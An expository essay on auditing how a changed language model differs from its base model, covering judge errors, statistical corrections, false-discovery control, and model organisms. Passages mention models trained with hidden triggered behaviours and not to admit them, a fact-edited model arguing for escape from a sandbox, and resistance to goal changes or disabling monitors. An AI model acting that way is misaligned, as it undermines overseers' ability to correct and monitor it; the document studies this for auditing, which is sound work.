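Human labels are expensive, but agreement between two language models can be a misleading substitute because it rises when both models make the same mistakes. If each model labels 90% of outputs correctly on a yes-or-no code, they will agree on about 82% of outputs when their errors are independent and on all of them when their errors are identical.

| Overlap in the judges' errors | How often they agree | How often an agreed label is right |
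|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 82% | 99% |
| Half of each judge's errors shared | 90% | 94% |
| All errors shared | 100% | 90% |

The judges that agree most often are the ones whose agreement is worth least.

Language models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, which excludes agreement that comes from both being right. The overlap was substantially higher for more accurate models, and for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. Choosing a more accurate second judge could therefore make the check less independent.

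Switching to a different type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with specialised decision models and finds that the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even when told to watch for problems its developer had warned about. Shared training may be the reason, but the human raters may also have followed conventions that the rubric left out. Judges that read the rubric literally would then all differ from the raters in the same way.

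Judges also tend to favour models that resemble them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), the correlation between a judge's scores for other models and their similarity to the judge averaged 0.84. Better models are often more similar to a capable judge, but a significant relationship remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. This bias could distort a comparison between a base model and a changed model. If a developer fine-tunes a model on GPT-5's writing and an auditor uses GPT-5 as the judge, the changed model might get more favourable labels because it sounds like the judge. A yes-or-no code such as refusal is probably less open to this bias than a rating of honesty or quality.

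A second judge is more useful for finding outputs that people should read. Dubois and colleagues suggest running several models and treating disagreements between them as a sign that a case is unclear. An auditor can add these cases to the validation set.

### How accurate labels can give a false comparison

A judge can do well on a validation set and still lead to the wrong conclusion about which model shows a behaviour more. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured this risk with 37 labelling tasks from social science, 18 language models and 13 million machine labels. They tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each, they ran the same significance test on the human labels and again on the machine labels, then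 compared the conclusions.

The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. With GPT-4o's labels, the test found a difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none, missed 32% of the real differences and got the direction of another 4% wrong. A test at the usual 5% level should produce false differences far less often. Labels chosen at random produced them in only 8% of cases, which suggests that the models made more errors on one group than on the other.

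High accuracy reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion but did not remove it. On one task, some labels had an F1 score of 93% and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. The risk was no lower on tasks where people agreed well. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference, so an analyst who wanted a particular result could usually get it. The judge and its prompt therefore belong among the choices an auditor fixes in advance.

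These figures may not apply directly to a current audit. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and many of the errors occurred where the human labels gave a borderline result. But Baumann and colleagues had removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, so real material could be harder to label. Their comparison of two groups of texts has the same structure as a comparison of a base model's outputs with a changed model's.

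### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

An auditor who knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity can use a short formula to correct a rate for the expected effect of the judge's errors. Epidemiologists use the same correction when they estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The judge described earlier flagged 8% of the base model's outputs for endorsing deception. If further checking puts its sensitivity at 0.90 and its specificity at 0.95, the corrected rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.85, or about 3.5%. More than half of the 800 flagged outputs would then be false alarms.

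Now suppose the judge flags 6% of the changed model's 10,000 outputs, down from 8% for the base model. With this many outputs, the fall is far too large to be chance, and a summary might report that the changed model endorses deception less. But perhaps the judge tends to wrongly flag stories in which a character lies, and the changed model writes fewer stories. The judge's specificity would then be higher on the changed model's outputs, say 0.97. The corrected rate is (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.87, or about 3.4%, which is nearly the same as the base model's corrected rate of 3.5%. An auditor who had measured specificity only on the base model's outputs, and used 0.95 for both models, would have put the changed model's rate at 1.2%, making the false improvement look even larger.

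The accuracy of the correction depends on the estimates that go into it. If the specificity of 0.95 came from 200 harmless outputs, its 95% interval would run from about 0.92, which gives a corrected rate of zero, to 0.98, which gives 6.8%. Having people check the flagged outputs directly is a more efficient way to deal with false alarms. If they confirm 80 out of 200, correctly flagged outputs make up 3.2% of all outputs, give or take about half a percentage point. The main uncertainty is then how many instances the judge missed, which is another reason to label plenty of unflagged outputs.

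Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a more general method. It applies to averages, differences and regression results as well as rates, and it doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. People label a random sample, and the auditor measures how far the judge's result on that sample differs from theirs. The auditor then subtracts this difference from the judge's result on the full set. Suppose the judge flags 8% of the base model's 10,000 outputs. People label 500 of them and mark 20 (4%), while the judge flags 42 of the same 500 (8.4%). The judge's rate is 4.4 points too high on the sample, so the corrected rate for the full set is 8 − 4.4, or 3.6%.

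However inaccurate the judge is, this estimate is unbiased if the labelled outputs are a random sample and the human labels are right. But a poor judge makes the estimate less precise. In this example, the 95% interval would be about ±2.0 points, compared with ±1.6 if the auditor ignored the judge and used only the 500 human labels. Later versions of the method solve this by weighting the judge's labels according to how informative they are. The best weight here is about 0.4, which narrows the interval to ±1.3 points.

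Baumann and colleagues tested two related methods, design-based supervised learning and confidence-driven inference. Both reduced false differences to the rate the significance test is meant to allow, but the share of real differences they missed rose by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels alone gave false differences about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% when the researchers mixed human and machine labels without a correction.

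For a safety team, missing an increase in deception can be worse than a false alarm, so an auditor should publish the interval with the corrected change. With 500 human labels for each model and the weighted method, the corrected change from 3.5% to 3.4% would have an interval of about ±1.8 percentage points, so the changed model might still endorse deception 1.5 times as often as the base model.

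## Testing whether each theme is true of the models

A corrected rate measures how often one labelled behaviour occurs, but a summary may contain twenty claims about differences that nobody thought to label. Each claim needs its own test on held-out outputs.

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates several methods in which a language model questions another model and reports patterns in its behaviour, such as the dishes for which it writes longer recipes in French than in English. The questioning model decided for itself what counted as a pattern, with no separate test. When the researchers retested each reported pattern with 100 new queries, they estimated that 40% to 95% were false, depending on the method. A language model can easily mistake a few examples, such as a few long French recipes, for a pattern.

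### The blinded test

Pope and colleagues test each hypothesis by having the judge read held-out outputs one at a time and score each from 0 (certainly the changed model) to 100 (certainly the base model). The judge sees the prompt for each output but not the model's name. For each hypothesis, half the outputs come from each model.

Suppose the judge scores three base outputs at 80, 60 and 40, and three changed outputs at 70, 30 and 20. The base output scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs of one base output and one changed output, so the AUC is 7/9, or 0.78. A tied pair would count as half.

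The Mann–Whitney test then asks how often chance would separate the scores at least this well if the hypothesis gave the judge no help. With six outputs the answer is 20% of the time, so an AUC of 0.78 proves very little. With more outputs, a much lower AUC can be convincing. Pope and colleagues give a planning formula for the lowest AUC that counts as significant:

minimum AUC ≈ 0.5 + z / √(3N)

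N is the total number of outputs judged, and z depends on how strict the test is. For a single hypothesis at the usual 5% level, z is 1.645. With 120 outputs, the minimum is 0.5 + 1.645 / √360, or about 0.59.

### Testing 135 hypotheses at once

A 5% level is too lenient for a long list. If an auditor tested 135 useless hypotheses this way, about seven would pass. Pope and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted hypotheses that are false. For 135 hypotheses and a limit of 5%, it works as follows:

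1. Rank the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the smallest a limit of 0.05 × 1/135, the next 0.05 × 2/135, and so on up to 0.05.
3. Find the last p-value in the ranking that is within its limit.
4. Accept that hypothesis and every one ranked before it.

If only one hypothesis passes, its p-value must be below 0.05/135, or 0.00037. That makes z about 3.37, and with 120 outputs the minimum AUC is 0.5 + 3.37 / √360, or about 0.68. The requirement loosens as more hypotheses pass. On the Persona prompts, an average of 108 of the 135 hypotheses about the reasoning-trained model passed. The p-value limit for the 108th is 0.04, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.59, the same as that of the weakest accepted hypothesis.

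A 5% rate allows about five false hypotheses among the 108 that passed, but the actual number is probably about one. Only 27 of the 135 hypotheses failed, which suggests that no more than about 30 were useless, and each useless hypothesis had a 4% chance of passing. The procedure does not identify which hypotheses are false, and "false" here means only that the hypothesis does not help the judge tell the two models apart.

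The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee can fail when the tests depend on each other in certain ways, which may happen if an auditor tests many overlapping claims on the same outputs. Madras and colleagues use a version called eBH, whose guarantee holds under any dependence. It replaces each p-value with an e-value, which is like the payout from a one-dollar bet against the claim that there is no pattern. If there is no pattern, the bet returns a dollar or less on average, so a large payout is evidence of a pattern.

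The extra safety makes it harder for hypotheses to pass. One standard conversion sets the e-value to 0.5 divided by the square root of the p-value. For 108 of 135 hypotheses to pass at 5%, basic eBH then requires each to have an e-value of at least 25, which means a p-value of at most 0.0004 instead of 0.04. In the experiments by Madras and colleagues, who used a somewhat more lenient form, eBH brought false discoveries down to about the 10% target, but the methods made 36% fewer true discoveries on average. Part of that loss probably came from using half the queries for testing instead of searching.

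### Results for three real interventions

Pope and colleagues tested 200 hypotheses for each of three changed models: one trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, one with ten edited facts, and one trained to forget Harry Potter. The figures below are averages over three runs. An AUC "in other contexts" is calculated on prompts from groups other than the one that produced the hypothesis.

| Changed model | Prompt bank | Accepted / tested | AUC in its own context | AUC in other contexts |
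|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning-trained | Persona | 108 / 135 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| | BOLD | 25.3 / 50 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| | TruthfulQA | 12.7 / 15 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Fact-edited | Persona | 41 / 135 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| | BOLD | 37.3 / 50 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| | TruthfulQA | 12.7 / 15 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Harry Potter unlearning | Persona | 0 / 135 | – | – |
| | BOLD | 10 / 50 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.7 / 15 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

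GPT-5 wrote 135 hypotheses about how the unlearned model differed on questions of personality and values, and the most reassuring result is that none of them passed. Their average AUC was 0.50, which is what useless hypotheses would produce. A lack of data can't explain this, because each hypothesis about the unlearned model got 400 judgements, compared with 120 for the reasoning-trained model. A lone hypothesis with an AUC of 0.60 would have passed.

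The model's values could have changed despite the zero, because the test covers only differences that GPT-5 proposed and is one-sided. If GPT-5 describes a real difference but assigns it to the wrong model, the AUC falls below 0.5 and the pipeline discards the hypothesis. The hypothesis is wrong and should be discarded, but the report then omits the real difference. Pope and colleagues saw this happen with some TruthfulQA hypotheses.

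The fact-edited model shows the opposite danger, that a weak difference can sound alarming. One accepted hypothesis is that the edited model treats a sandbox, a restricted environment for running an AI, as imprisonment and more often argues for escape. The AUC for this hypothesis was 0.58, meaning that if the judge scored one random output from each model, it would put them in the right order 58% of the time. In other contexts the AUC was 0.49, no better than guessing. A summary could fairly say that the edited model argues for escape slightly more often when the prompt is about sandboxes, but "the edited model wants to escape" would be badly misleading.

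### How true hypotheses can produce a false theme

All these figures are about hypotheses, but a safety team usually reads themes, which Pope and colleagues have not yet tested. They also warn that a hypothesis can pass the test even if some of its clauses are inaccurate.

Suppose ten accepted hypotheses all describe the changed model as reasoning step by step and welcoming human supervision. The difference in step-by-step reasoning is real and easy to recognise, so the judge uses it to identify the model, and every hypothesis gets an AUC of about 0.90. But the two models welcome supervision equally often. GPT-5 then reads the ten hypotheses and writes the theme "Welcomes human supervision", with ten citations. The theme is false, although all ten hypotheses passed a valid test. Controlling the false discovery rate can't prevent this, because the judge can use each hypothesis to tell the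 models apart, so all ten count as true discoveries.

The same false clause could appear in all ten citations, because one language model wrote all the hypotheses. It could easily have made the same mistake each time by reading a careful, methodical tone as a sign of responsibility.

A hypothesis can score well without describing the real change. In the experiments with known personas, hypotheses that did not describe the planted persona still had an average AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.96 for those that did. Most of the hypotheses that missed the persona captured a related but vaguer trait. *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text* (2025) notes a similar limit in its held-out test, which gives evidence that two groups of texts differ but does not clearly show how.

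Rare behaviours are a separate problem because they barely affect the AUC. If a behaviour appears in 2% of the changed model's outputs and never in the base model's, and the outputs are otherwise alike, even a perfect judge gets an AUC of only 0.51. One accepted hypothesis about the fact-edited model mentions religious marketing, "occasional" hate speech and a wish for global influence. Its AUC of 0.61 is almost no evidence about the hate speech, but the theme on ideological extremity still includes it.

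Counting citations does not solve either problem. In the table for the reasoning-trained model, the theme that the model identifies itself as an AI without personal goals cites 26 hypotheses, while the theme that it accepts changes to its goals cites one. A safety team would probably care more about the second theme, because a model that resists changes to its goals is harder to correct. Only testing the themes themselves would show whether the second is true and whether the first contains a false clause.

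### Testing the theme itself

The fix is to treat each theme as a new hypothesis. According to GPT-5's table, the reasoning-trained model "promotes disclosure, audits, and human supervision", while the base model entertains secrecy, deception, autonomy and acquiring power. That description contains seven claims, one of which could be rewritten for testing as "When a prompt brings up monitoring, the changed model expresses more approval of human supervision than the base model does."

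The auditor should test each theme on data that no earlier step has used. This rules out the outputs that GPT-5 read when writing hypotheses. It also rules out the outputs used to validate the hypotheses, because they determined which hypotheses GPT-5 saw when it wrote the themes. The auditor therefore needs to divide the prompts into three sets at the start: one for writing hypotheses, one for validating them and one for testing themes.

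This test can need less data than the earlier one. With 19 themes instead of 135 hypotheses, and 120 outputs for each, if only one theme were true, it would need an AUC of about 0.65 to pass instead of 0.68. Splitting the themes into single claims makes the list longer and reduces this advantage, so an auditor might test only the claims that could affect a decision.

The question put to the judge should also change. If the judge has to guess which model wrote an output, it can use any clue that happens to go with the claim. A judge that has to say whether the output approves of supervision has less opportunity to do so. Kempf and colleagues use a judge of roughly this kind. It reads both models' replies to one prompt, in random order and without names, and decides which reply fits the hypothesis better, or that neither does. They then report two numbers:

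- **Frequency** is the share of prompts on which the judge chose one of the replies.
- **Accuracy** is the share of those choices that match the hypothesis. Chance is 50%.

Earlier work had combined frequency and accuracy into a single score, equivalent to frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). Kempf and colleagues point out that this gives a behaviour found on 10% of prompts with perfect accuracy the same score, 0.10, as one found on every prompt with 55% accuracy. Their results show why this matters for safety. The table lists four of their hypotheses, with the combined score added.

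| Hypothesis | Frequency | Accuracy | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 3.4% | 100% | 0.03 |
| Newer Gemini release uses tables | 11.4% | 96.5% | 0.11 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen makes up facts | 39.1% | 71.3% | 0.17 |
| Newer Gemini release uses clear headings and sections | 87.4% | 70.0% | 0.35 |

The combined score ranks harmful advice last and headings first. Reporting the two numbers separately shows that the harmful advice was rare but always came from the fine-tuned model.

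Both numbers need intervals. The test had 500 prompts, so 3.4% is 17 cases. All 17 came from the fine-tuned model, but the true accuracy could be as low as about 80%, and the true frequency could be from 2% to 5%.

The judge picked the fine-tuned Qwen model's reply as the better fit on about 28% of prompts and the base model's on about 11%, so an accuracy of 71.3% doesn't mean that the fine-tuned model made up facts in 71.3% of its replies. The frequency depends on how readily the judge answers "neither". Kempf and colleagues told their judge to work through four tie-breaking rules before giving that answer, which may make slight differences look common. For tables, at least, the frequency was close to a direct count.

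### Checking citations and looking for counterexamples

A theme can pass a statistical test for the wrong reason, so someone also has to read the evidence for it. They should first check whether each cited hypothesis contains the theme's claim and whether the outputs behind that hypothesis support the claim.

One theme in the unlearned model's table, that the model drifts to unrelated subjects such as K-pop, is a good candidate for this test. A hypothesis behind it describes the base model writing about Guitar Hero and Western musicians, and the unlearned model writing about the K-pop singers Eric Nam and Jay Park. But the BOLD prompts are openings of Wikipedia sentences, many of them about named people. Another accepted hypothesis describes one actor as a "shared item" between the two models' samples, which suggests that GPT-5 was mostly comparing replies to different prompts. If the unlearned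 model's prompts were about those singers, it had not drifted. GPT-5 could not have detected this when it wrote the theme, because it was given only the hypotheses. An auditor with the prompts could check this in minutes.

The auditor can start looking for counterexamples among the cases that the judge assigned to the wrong model. For the claim that the fine-tuned Qwen model makes up facts, these are the prompts on which the base model seemed to make up more. If most of these prompts are about recent events, for example, the auditor can restrict the claim to other subjects and test the narrower version on new prompts.

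An auditor can also write prompts meant to disprove the claim. Google DeepMind's interpretability team built an agent that does this by sending its own prompts to two models. The team instructed it to assume that the models are identical and to look for prompts on which its hypothesis fails. In one trial, the changed model had a hidden instruction to reply in French whenever a prompt had fewer than 30 words. The agent reported that the model answered in French up to about 175 characters and in English above about 180. It needed examples of English replies as well as French ones to find that boundary.

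### Tests with known answers

All these checks apply to one summary at a time. Researchers test whether a method can be trusted in general by running it on models whose differences they already know.

The simplest test compares a model with itself. Any difference the method reports is then false, so a pipeline that controls the false discovery rate at 5% should report a difference in no more than about one run in 20. Google DeepMind's team tried this with its agent and describes the rate of false findings as low. Any auditor can do the same by splitting the base model's outputs in half and labelling one half as the changed model. The test has a serious gap, because a false clause must be joined to a true one to pass validation, and two identical models provide no true clauses. A method could therefore pass this test and still produce false themes.

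Pope and colleagues deliberately introduced differences instead. Their persona experiments tested 36 personas one at a time, with four runs each. They left out prompts about the persona itself, so a model posing as a Hindu, for example, answered prompts about the 35 other traits. Every run succeeded under their main rule, which requires a match from only one of the 35 contexts.

That rule is easy to satisfy by accident. Even if the judge wrongly accepted a match in only 5% of contexts, 35 independent contexts would produce a false success in 83% of runs (1 − 0.95³⁵). The average share of contexts with a match, 65%, is better evidence.

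Recovery rates for individual personas varied widely around the average. The wish to influence the world was recovered in 88% of contexts, but opposition to LGBTQ rights in only 10%, or about 14 of the 140 contexts across four runs. A false-match rate of 5% would account for seven of the 14, and a rate of 10% for all of them. Pope and colleagues think the model was reluctant to play this persona at all. Support for gun rights (46%) had a different problem, because the model expressed it only when a prompt touched on related subjects.

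A stricter rule would require at least 18 of the 35 contexts to match. With a 5% rate of accidental matches, a persona would almost never pass by chance. The published averages suggest that 28 of the 36 personas would pass. An auditor could trust that result more than a perfect score under the easier rule.

Even so, the personas were an easy test, because Pope and colleagues chose traits that show up in ordinary writing. The average AUC for the personas was 0.94, compared with 0.74 for the reasoning-trained model on Persona prompts and 0.59 for the unlearned model on BOLD. Pope and colleagues scored only the hypotheses, and nobody has yet shown how often GPT-5's thematic summary would name the planted persona or how many false themes it would add.

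Model organisms are harder, because their behaviour comes from training instead of an instruction. Kempf and colleagues tried two, and their methods detected the Qwen model's harmful advice but not the Gemma model's assumption that its user was a woman. The Gemma model did make this assumption when they asked it what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of their 1,000 prompts were well suited to reveal it. Even with 513 suitable prompts from a larger collection, they found no significant difference between the two models.

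Google DeepMind's agent missed the same assumption, although it could write its own prompts and might have asked about weddings. The team attributes this to the model organism, which also differed from its base model in more obvious ways. Auditors could face the same problem with a real fine-tuned model, because obvious side effects can distract from a hidden one. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* argues that methods that compare a fine-tuned model with its base fail to isolate the unusual behaviour auditors are looking for. One remedy it proposes is to amplify the difference between the two models during text generation, so that words the fine-tuned model would rarely produce become more likely to appear.

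The agent did better with behaviours that the team had planted using hidden instructions, each tied to a trigger such as a short prompt or a mention of an animal. It was much better at identifying the behaviour than the trigger. In one case, a model changed its Python indentation only when the prompt mentioned an animal, but the agent reported that the model always used the changed indentation. As a theme, that would be false for most prompts. A test of a theme should therefore include prompts where the difference should not appear.

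*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) has the largest collection of model organisms. It contains 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to admit it. An agent questions one model, without a base model for comparison, and then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and in 58.0% with the best additional tool.

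This benchmark also counts a run as a success if any guess matches. A false-match rate of 5% per guess would produce accidental success in 40% of runs, which is more than the agent achieved with ordinary chat. The actual false-match rate must be lower, because the agent succeeded in only 22.3% of runs with the least helpful tool. If the guesses are independent, the rate is at most 2.5%. The researchers could measure it exactly by comparing each model's guesses with the behaviours of the other models.

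Sheshadri and colleagues also found that success depended heavily on how they had trained the behaviour into the models. The best tool found the behaviour in 87% of runs when the models had learned it from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. The tool helped much less when the models had learned from example conversations. A high score on one kind of model organism is therefore weak evidence of how well a tool would work on a model that changed in some other way.

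### From a difference to a cause or a disposition

Passing all these tests is evidence only that the two models' replies to these prompts differ in the way the theme describes. Readers will often take the theme to mean that the intervention caused the difference, or that the model has a lasting disposition to behave this way, but both claims need more evidence.

The claim about cause is the easier one to support. Both models answered the same prompts, so the prompts cannot explain the difference as long as the analysis compares the two models' replies to each prompt. But the auditor also has to rule out differences in how the outputs were produced, such as Pope and colleagues' deletion of reasoning text from only one model's replies.

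Even then, "the intervention" may describe the cause too broadly. The base model in the reasoning experiment was Llama-3.1-8B, apparently in the raw form that Meta had not trained to act as an assistant. Its replies included quizzes, stray links and several conflicting answers to one prompt, which is typical of such models. Any assistant training might therefore make it stay on topic and identify as an AI, whether or not the training used DeepSeek's reasoning. Meta's own assistant version of the model would be a good control. If it differs from the raw model in the same ways, the summary should not present those themes as side effects of training on reasoning.

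The fact-editing experiment has a similar weakness, because it used only one set of ten edits. The drift towards Albania and the USSR probably came from those particular facts. To learn what fact editing does in general, someone would have to repeat the experiment with other facts and see which themes remain.

A disposition is harder to establish. The prompts behind the theme about supervision asked the model whether it would say a given statement, so the replies are largely the model's description of itself. Several recent studies found that such descriptions predict behaviour poorly. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did (0.35 against 0.24 on the study's measure). The paper attributes this to models having general knowledge of how AI systems behave but little specific knowledge of themselves.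 *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared nine models' descriptions of themselves with ratings by people, and found the two unrelated or opposed on every trait except verbosity. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) likewise found that, for several traits, models that rated themselves higher on a statement tended to act on it less.

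Some earlier work found that stated values predict behaviour in particular settings, so the replies about supervision are some evidence of how the models would act and a reason to run a more direct test. An auditor could give both models a long task with a monitoring tool that slows them down and that they can switch off, then count how often each model switches it off. The auditor would need several such tasks, because a model might leave the monitor on in one setting and disable it in another. Until someone has run these tests, the summary should state only that the changed model more often writes approvingly of human supervision when asked about it.

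## Repeating the analysis to see which themes return

The line about human supervision came from a single run of the pipeline. Even if it passes every test on held-out outputs, a second run might produce a summary that doesn't mention supervision. A safety team that saw only the second summary would then make its decision without that information. An auditor can find out how likely this is by repeating the analysis.

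### What to change between runs

A repetition can change nothing at all or almost everything. The table runs from the easiest test to the hardest.

| What changes | What it means if the themes return |
|---|---|
| Nothing | They don't depend on chance in how the analyst model writes |
| The sample of outputs | They don't depend on which outputs the analyst model happened to read |
| The wording of the instructions | They don't depend on one phrasing |
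| The judge | The hypotheses behind them don't depend on one judge's habits |
| The analyst model | They don't depend on one model's way of reading |
| The team | They don't depend on one team's choices, including choices nobody wrote down |

Getting the same result from repeated runs is weak evidence that the result will hold when the prompt is reworded. *When Stability Fails* (2026) describes language models that picked out important genes from experimental data. In one test of repeated runs, the models returned the same genes every time. But small changes in wording, such as asking for a ranking instead of a selection, often changed the list a great deal.

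Changing one thing at a time is best at first. The strongest evidence of reproducibility an auditor can get is another team finding the same themes with its own prompts, judge and analyst model. But if that team finds different themes, nobody can tell which change was responsible, and the different prompts may have drawn out different behaviour.

### Why the same settings can give different text

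In practice, neither a temperature of zero nor a fixed seed guarantees that a language model will produce identical text from the same prompt. Both should work in theory. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the most likely next token. At higher temperatures, it draws tokens at random, and a fixed seed (the starting number for the draws) should make it repeat the same draws.

The reason is that a computer stores a limited number of digits, so rounding can make the total depend on the order of additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the order varies because servers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the calculation is divided up. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a user can't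 control. In one of the lab's tests, reported in *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, 1,000 identical requests to a Qwen model produced 80 different outputs, which all matched for the first 102 tokens before diverging.

A seed doesn't help with this, because it controls only the random draws and not the rounding differences, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. These differences hardly matter when the model is nearly certain of the next token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that they matter most for tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. Reasoning models are especially sensitive to them, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, because a small difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought. GPT-5, the analyst model that Pope and colleagues used, is a reasoning model.

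Auditors who run an open model on their own machines can get the same text on every run if they accept slower output. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode for this in SGLang, a program for running language models. The mode makes seeds work as expected and slows generation by about 34% on average. Companies that serve many customers have less reason to offer it. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), one request for repeatable text forced a whole batch onto slower calculations and cut the server's output by 56%.

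Auditors may not be able to choose the temperature of a commercial model. Anthropic, for example, returns an error if a user sets a non-default temperature on Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8. Companies also withdraw old versions. Anthropic scheduled the September 2025 version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for retirement on 30 November 2026, about 14 months after the date in its name (*Claude Platform release notes*, 2026). Pope and colleagues recorded the exact version of GPT-5 they used, but once OpenAI withdraws it, outsiders won't be able to repeat the steps that depended on it. Their main judge was an open Qwen model, which anyone can keep. Auditors should save every output, hypothesis and score, so that others can still redo the remaining steps after a model is withdrawn.

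Repeating a run exactly helps confirm that a published summary came from the stated pipeline. To measure how often themes recur, the auditor should change the seed on every run, because an exact copy of the first run adds no new evidence about its themes.

### Deciding when two themes are the same

Themes rarely come back in the same words. The two methods that Kempf and colleagues compared produced different hypotheses about the Qwen model trained on risky financial advice. One was about harmful advice, and the other was about "advice presented as a simplified or overly confident solution". Someone who knows how the model was trained might count these as one finding, but without that knowledge, a reader might reasonably treat overconfidence and harm as different things.

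Suppose two runs produce six themes each, and an auditor decides that four are shared, which leaves eight distinct themes. The Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared themes by the number of distinct ones, is 4/8, or 0.5.

Kappa, which many researchers would calculate instead, also depends on how many themes neither run reported, and there is no natural list of those.

| Candidate themes counted | In both runs | In one run | In neither | Kappa |
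|---|---|---|---|---|
| The eight reported themes | 4 | 4 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Twelve unreported themes added | 4 | 4 | 12 | 0.52 |
| Ninety-two unreported themes added | 4 | 4 | 92 | 0.65 |

Every row uses the same two summaries. An auditor could move kappa from worse than chance to "substantial" by adding themes to the list that neither summary reported. (However long the list gets, kappa stays below 0.67, the positive agreement, 2 × 4/12.) The Jaccard index avoids this problem because it ignores unreported themes.

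The index still depends on how themes are matched. If a looser rule pairs a fifth theme, there are seven distinct themes and the index rises to 5/7, or 0.71.

Most automated pipelines match themes by cosine similarity. An embedding model converts each theme into a list of numbers, and two themes count as the same if the similarity between their lists is high enough, where the maximum is 1. These scores are hard to interpret without a threshold. *Automated Thematic Analysis for Clinical Qualitative Data* (2026) reports that machine-written themes "align" with those of experts, at an average similarity of 0.49. Other studies would not count that score as a match, although scores from different embedding models aren't strictly comparable. Opposite themes can also score high. "Welcomes human supervision" and "resists human supervision" share a subject and most of their words, so the direction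 of each theme needs a separate check.

Two lists of themes can also match poorly because one uses broader themes than the other. The workflow in *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026) produced fewer and larger themes than a human analyst did. If one list has six broad themes and another divides the same material into twelve, matching them one to one allows at most six pairs, so the Jaccard index can't exceed 0.5. Letting one theme match several others removes this limit, but then a vague theme such as "different tone" can match almost anything.

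### High kappa with missing themes

Jain, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics*, had three language models each analyse the same interview six times. The interviewee was a therapist who combines art therapy with ketamine treatment. Each run had its own seed, which also appeared in the instructions as a label, so the six prompts differed slightly. The average kappa between runs was 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.85 for GPT-4o and 0.84 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of which count as almost perfect agreement on Landis and Koch's scale.

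The researchers then merged themes with a similarity above 0.70 and kept those that appeared in at least half of a model's runs. Gemini, which had the highest kappa, had six such themes. Two appeared in five of the six runs (83%), one in four runs, and the other three in three runs (50%). The only theme to appear in all six runs came from Claude, which had the lowest kappa.

Kappa treats themes that both runs leave out as agreements, as in the worked example, which could be part of the explanation but not all of it. The recurrence counts imply that two Gemini runs differ, on average, on three of its six themes. For those six themes, average kappa could not exceed 0.75, however many unreported candidates the calculation included. The kappa of 0.91 is compatible with these counts only if it covers a different set of themes or uses a different matching rule, and Jain and colleagues do not list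 the candidates they counted. They may have matched themes at a broader level. The instructions asked every run for the same kinds of material, such as the therapist's methods and the clients' experiences, so runs compared at that level would nearly always agree.

The similarity figures are also inconsistent. Jain and colleagues report an average cosine similarity of 95.3% between Gemini's runs, but their chart of individual pairs shows values mostly between 0.78 and 0.91, which cannot average 0.95. Even if every pair scored 0.91 and the average included each run's perfect similarity to itself, the result would be about 0.93.

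Comparing the models is more informative. About 60% to 70% of themes overlapped across the three. One shared theme was the therapist's use of Internal Family Systems, an approach that treats the mind as a set of parts. It appeared in only half of Gemini's runs, but five of GPT-4o's runs and four of Claude's also produced it, which gives it more support than it has from Gemini alone. This result also depends on how themes are matched, because the Claude theme that seems to have counted as a match also covers art therapy and ketamine.

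### How often themes return

Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026) measured recurrence directly in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*. They gave eight recent models the same 100 records of customer feedback and asked three questions, such as what the top three complaints were. They requested ten runs for each question and matched themes one to one, with a similarity threshold of 0.82. Their measure, theme churn, is the share of themes in two runs that have no match in the other run. In the example with four shared themes out of six, churn is 0.33.

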